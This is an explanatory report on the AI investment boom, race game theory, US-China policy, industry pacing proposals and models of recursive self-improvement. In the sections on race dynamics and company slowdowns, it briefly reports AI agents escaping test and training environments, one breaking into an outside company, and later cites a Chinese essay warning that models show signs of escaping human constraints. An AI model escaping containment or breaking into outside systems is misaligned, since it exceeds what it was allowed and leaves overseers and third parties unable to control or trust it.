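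The best reply is that customers are already paying. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. In the first half of the year, its revenue rose by 1,300% while its cost of serving customers rose by 135%. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew by 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum.

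By these figures, investors have so far paid for very little of Anthropic's spending, so the boom does not rest only on circular deals. Whether Anthropic's shares are worth $1.75 trillion is still uncertain, because that depends on profits many years away. Anthropic may also be doing better than its rivals. Radar Digital, for example, mentions a forecast that OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash.

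Investors can lose most of their money on a technology that works. A crash would probably slow AI progress by reducing the growth in spending, but the data centres would remain, and developers could rent them cheaply. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving, though more slowly if companies cut research.

### Power, chips and data

A company with enough money cannot always buy computing power when it wants it. Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The high price that Anthropic pays for short-term contracts also suggests that chips are scarce.

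Electricity may become the tightest limit. If a developer performs 3.75 times as many calculations each year, and its chips do 1.4 times as many per unit of electricity, its power use must grow about 2.7-fold a year. A company that uses one gigawatt today, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 140 gigawatts in five years, more than a quarter of the average electricity use of the United States. Developers can build their own gas plants or move to places with spare power, but neither could support such growth for long.

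Chip production is also slow to expand. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a new factory takes years to build. A sudden rise in spending can therefore raise chip prices without producing many more chips.

The supply of text is also limited, because people have written only so much. The compute needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer that increases both equally needs ten times as much text to make good use of a hundred times as much compute. Patel and Han's experiment suggests that developers can get much more out of the text they have by selecting it better. Genewein and colleagues think models could also learn from data they generate themselves, through practice in simulations and the real world. This works best where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics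 and programming.

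## Why companies and states hurry, and what slows them

A developer that spends longer on safety may let a less careful rival finish first. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI research. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, helps explain this pressure and what might relieve it.

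### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

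Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams all know one another's abilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It compares two results:

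- If it overtakes the leader, it succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, which is also the value of this choice.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. This choice is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest level that gives its rival no reason to overtake:

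leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.6, which is better for it than the 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 it would get by letting the leader win. At an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

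The danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's ability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in ability matter more than the speed a team can gain by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
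|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with μ (how much ability matters) at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

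Information is dangerous in this model because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out a great deal, including governments and customers. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and can make money from second place. It also assumes that all teams dislike one another equally and know exactly how dangerous their choices are. In practice, developers disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic one is likely to take the most risk.

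Mark Zuckerberg thinks customers make a large difference. In September he said, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). If he is right, some safety work helps a company compete. This is plausible for an agent that deletes its user's files, but customers punish only the failures they notice, and the harm may fall on someone else. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in it.

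### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) describes a study which found that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over AGI. The stag hunt is another game with similar choices but a different solution. It is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

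| Your choice and your rival's | Your result in a prisoner's dilemma | Your result in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| You race, your rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| You hold back, your rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Racing earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A promise to hold back is worth little unless someone can punish a player who breaks it.

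In the stag hunt, a player who expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable once both players trust it. But mutual racing is also stable. With these numbers, a player should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence even without penalties.

The game the players are in depends largely on what they think winning would bring. If a winner would probably lose control of its superintelligence, winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the race is a stag hunt. If the winner would keep control and gain a lasting advantage, the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants planned a US government response to AGI. Those who thought the first to have AGI would gain an advantage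 recommended more aggressive action.

Players who meet repeatedly can also punish each other later, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US-China race as a series of interactions so that it can be analyzed in this way. But the threat of punishment fails if a player believes the next round will settle the contest for good.

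### What happened when companies slowed down

In September 2026, Amodei of Anthropic asked the industry to slow its progress. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, had said AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

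OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from its training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to other projects, including alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also try waiting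 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

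| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all office work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay to the training run sets progress back by only a few days because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's staff and existing models can still look for better algorithms, and the run will benefit from whatever they find. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, but researchers can meanwhile use the previous one, which is usually only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day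 wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

These estimates are uncertain, and Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. They also measure only the delay. If 100 extra people found a better way to detect deception in those six weeks, the benefit could be much larger than two or three days suggests.

OpenAI replied the same day with a proposal that would apply to everyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to any that did not.

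They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which expresses a model's pretraining loss as a number of equally likely tokens. Perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, which a company under a perplexity limit could still use to make its models more capable. Anthropic published comparable figures for its models in early December. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks perplexity could help as one of several measures. OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

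A pure prisoner's dilemma would not produce even these voluntary delays. The race model allows for them, but it predicts that a leader will be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic's delay fits that prediction, because it gained only a few days. Both companies want rules that would also restrain their rivals, and a government may have to create those rules. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for safety.

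### The United States and China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to preserve its lead. The details have changed several times. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead allows more safety if enmity stays the same. But if export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.75, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

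Competitors can also reduce a lead by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, every American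 advance also helps the companies trying to catch up, and no American company can count on a long lead.

On October 4, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). A month later he said he did not mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). The two governments have also begun to cooperate a little. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

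**Is China racing to AGI?** Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download, which are only months behind the leading American ones. The alleged distillation would show how much they want to catch up, though a company might distill a model just to sell a good chatbot.

The Chinese government's plans point more towards using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest in similar terms, as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and argues that American security officials are wrongly preparing for a sprint to AGI.

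Chinese companies' spending is also some evidence against a sprint. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged about $53 billion over three years for cloud computing and AI, and later said it would spend more. Amazon's capital spending in a single quarter now exceeds the original pledge. However, export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so their low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition.

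In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). That same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation.

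An essay does not prove that China would stop, since American executives also warn of disaster while building more powerful models. It could even be an attempt to make a rival slow down. But officials who believed the essay would have good reason to see the race as a stag hunt. There is stronger evidence that China is trying to catch up and use AI throughout its economy than that the state has decided to reach superintelligence first. If American officials assume it has made that decision, they could help bring about the race they fear.

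### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose preventing a race by relying on fear instead of trust. They call their proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in return.

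Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin their argument with a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of its AI, everyone may suffer. Either way, the threatened state has a strong reason to stop the project. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They think all the major powers would expect this response and so would not try to dominate. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections.

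Nobody can see exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable to rival states, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI progress is gradual, and much of it comes from algorithms that do not show up in satellite pictures. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, examines whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. A state might attack too early because it had poor information, or wait until it was too late.

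Sabotage might also achieve little. Training runs can be fairly cheap, a developer can spread them over several sites, and stolen or copied weights survive the loss of a building. If postponing a run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, as estimated for Anthropic's delay, destroying one run may not delay them much either, unless the attack also stops the research. An attack large enough to do that could start a war between nuclear powers.

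Michael Mazarr of RAND prefers reassurance to threats of preventive war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience, so that each side has less to fear from the other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever the outcome of the race, rather than to win the race or slow it down. These approaches reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but they help less if a rival really could use a lead in AI to dominate everyone.

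### RAND's "Freedom of Action"

A longer RAND paper, published in September 2026, recommends that the United States avoid committing itself too early. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises this "Freedom of Action" strategy. Its aim is to secure an American advantage while making sure that humanity survives and keeps control over its future. The paper compares seven strategies the country might eventually need:

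| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from incidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above certain thresholds, with checks on compliance |
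| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work, and stop or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on competition and rapid improvement to make AI safe |

The best choice depends on facts nobody yet knows: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can live together stably, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether it can suppress a rival's programme. For example, a moratorium looks better if danger is close and countries can cooperate, while the case for speed is stronger if danger is distant.

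RAND wants the government to fund work that would be useful under several strategies, including AI safety research, better information about who has advanced chips, ways to verify an agreement, and emergency plans. It also wants security agencies to adapt to AI, and citizens and companies to understand it better.

This is sensible advice for an uncertain decision, but some options won't stay available. A moratorium becomes harder as more countries learn to build advanced AI and as the computing it requires gets cheaper. If development continues at full speed while the government prepares, the country has in effect chosen acceleration. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this is mostly what the United States is doing now. He compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

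### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

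Under the proposed ban, companies could still sell today's chatbots and build specialised systems such as AlphaFold. The ban would last only until both conditions were met, although the statement does not specify how much agreement would be enough.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Nobody could run DeepMind's test for superintelligence, and a government would have to act before a system passed it anyway. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but it would become less effective as algorithms improved. Lifland favours limiting the compute that companies use for AI research, which would also slow the search for better algorithms. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary use of the same chips.

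Amodei worries that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but the statement's supporters can reply that they want an international ban. Chips are hard to make and large data centres are hard to hide, which would help inspectors, at least while frontier training still needs both.

The disagreement also depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused and was determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

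## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation could build a better successor sooner than people would have, and progress could become extremely fast. This argument is older than the term AGI, and it is why many people want to slow automated AI research.

I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He concluded that building one would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make. His conclusion needs three premises:

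1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than any person.
3. Each machine would improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process going.

Good did not state the third premise, and it is the doubtful one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that an intelligence explosion may not follow even if machines can design better machines. The difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, or progress might have to wait for something else, such as computing power.

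The loop could start with AI much less capable than Good's machine. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a company able to train a frontier model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If each copy worked as well as a good AI researcher, the company would have far more researchers than any laboratory has today. But the first such systems might be very slow. If a model needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts.

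### A model of the loop

Forethought asks what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research.

The result depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the work ever done on AI software makes that software four times as efficient.

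For software efficiency to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so it gets through the work twice as fast:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many workers to do it, so the doubling time stays the same. Above 1, the doublings speed up, and below 1 they slow down. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

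| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 7.6 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 12 | 39.4 |
| **Total for five** | **40 months** | **60 months** | **119 months** |

At *r* = 1.5, the ratio is 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, so each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take a finite time, 12 ÷ (1 − 0.79), which is about 58 months using the unrounded ratio. The formula thus implies infinitely efficient software in less than five years. At *r* = 0.7, the ratio is about 1.35, and software efficiency doubles only three times in the same period.

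No real system could reach that infinity. The 31st doubling would take less than nine hours, but training a frontier model can take months. A fixed set of chips can also do only so much, however good the software is, so *r* must fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Genewein and colleagues expect such obstacles to produce an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up and later levels off. The acceleration could still do harm. In the *r* = 1.5 case, software would be a thousand times as efficient after ten doublings, or about 52 months, and nobody knows whether growth would start to slow before or after that.

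Progress could also be very fast for a while with *r* below 1. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and that a huge automated workforce might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about thirty times as efficient in ten months, even though each doubling took longer than the last. The pace of progress therefore depends on the size of the initial speed-up as well as on *r*.

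### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does the research by comparing how fast a field's software has improved with how fast its research effort has grown. Forethought reports these estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (getting more from the same data) | 1.6 |
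| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |

Computer vision is probably the most relevant of these to frontier AI, but its plausible values range from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling took 12 months, every later doubling would fit within three years at 2.4, while at 0.8 each doubling would take 19% longer than the last.

Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, because developers also gain from new abilities, better tools and training after the first stage. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed, a range that leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, while at 2 the formula would reach infinity in 41 months.

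The data are also weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that counts of research papers miss ideas that came from other fields or passed from universities to companies. If the actual research effort grew faster than the counts, *r* is lower than these estimates. The post recommends experiments instead of more analysis of the same historical data.

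Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 for language models, on the rough assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They then ask whether AI already helps enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. Gaining one point on Epoch's index of AI ability takes about 15% more effective compute, which better algorithms could provide. The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

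By this calculation, AI was speeding up research in September 2026, but not enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. The 9% figure is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### What could slow the loop

The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since *r* measures how quickly the work gets harder. But *r* can also fall suddenly. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some kinds of improvement than others, which could cause "growth spurts" that end when the improvements it is good at run out.

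**Computing power for experiments.** Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips, so many would be unable to test their ideas. The historical estimates of *r* come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from new chips.

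But better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and small experiments can replace some large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Small experiments are less useful for testing methods that help only large models. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

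Long training runs would also delay each new generation. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could make a run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

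**Tasks that resist automation.** Suppose AI makes 90% of a researcher's work a hundred times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The whole job becomes only about nine times faster, because the remaining 10% now takes up most of the time. If AI could speed up 99% of the work by the same factor, the job would become about 50 times faster. The overall speedup therefore depends mostly on the last few tasks, and a company could automate nearly everything and still be far from an intelligence explosion.

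The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can score each attempt, without becoming much better at managing people or practising law.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the most detailed criticism of the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that this requires an extraordinary rate of growth, sustained for a long time, and that supporters of the hypothesis have not provided the evidence such a claim needs.

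He argues first that ideas get harder to find, even in the fields with the fastest progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s maintaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This is a sound objection to Good's "unquestionably", but it does not show that *r* is below 1. In about 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which implies an *r* of about 5. Forethought similarly estimates 5 to 7 for the falling price of computing, though it warns that these figures may be too high. Chip research became much harder, but the chips improved even faster. Better chips caused no intelligence explosion because people did the research, and the number of engineers did not double every time the number of transistors did. If AI replaced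 the engineers, that limit would disappear.

Thorstad also argues that doubling computing power does not double intelligence. In chess, exponential growth in computing has produced only steady gains in playing strength. The force of this objection depends partly on how playing strength is measured, because a steady rise in a chess rating represents a rapid rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The loop also requires only that the same chips do twice as much useful research, which could come from running more copies of an AI rather than making each one twice as intelligent. But extra copies won't be enough if some discoveries require a more intelligent AI.

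Thorstad's other objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits, such as the supply of energy. The bottleneck objection is harder to answer and is the main reason Forethought lowers its own estimate of *r* when the number of chips is fixed. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. His case is strongest against a very long explosion, and most of it is consistent with a short one that stops after ten doublings.

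### Can AI do AI research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI models can choose good experiments. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting the best training text from a large, messy collection. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. It can use 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. Every model is paired with the same coding agent, so differences in the results come mainly from the choice of experiments.

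Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282, and one by an expert cost $9,123. The best models' efficiency on this measure doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

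If a laboratory gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment, that eases its shortage of computing power as much as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Models may also be able to skip some experiments by predicting the results. When Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of experiments and asked them to predict the scores, the best model's accuracy was about halfway between that of a simple guess and that of the most accurate prediction random variation allows.

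The final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but their ability to improve on it has grown more slowly. The tasks are also unusually well defined. Real research often lacks a known scoring method, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half.

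None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was not already in published research. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI agents can invent new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

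Choosing which problems to work on seems harder still for AI. In Anthropic's TASTE test, models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and their score is how often they agree with experienced researchers. The best model scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), and none did better. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers matched other experts' choices only 53% of the time before discussing their scores, which leaves little shared standard for a model to learn.

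AI can now plan experiments well when someone else has chosen the problem and a computer can score the result. In the tests so far, it is much worse at inventing methods, and it has not shown that it can choose research directions as well as experts do.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the chance that better research judgment alone would produce ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skills they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the same trend would probably make progress self-sustaining in a fully automated laboratory, but it might not if people still accounted for a third of research spending.

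### What companies report

Cunningham and colleagues collect several signs that AI already does much of the work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that one model made them about 4 times as productive.

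None of these figures directly measures how quickly AI is improving. AI can write long programs that do little, and a large rise in the computing used for coding may only mean that the starting figure was tiny. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

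The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29. The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to do more of the research each year just to keep progress at its old rate. The statements could also differ only in emphasis, since an executive has good reason to present the company's AI as powerful. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it gives figures, though the rate of progress may have changed since then.

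### "In the singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as software efficiency does in the formula when *r* is above 1. Writers on AI usually use the word more loosely to mean a period of very rapid progress. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term in a 2005 book, expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045.

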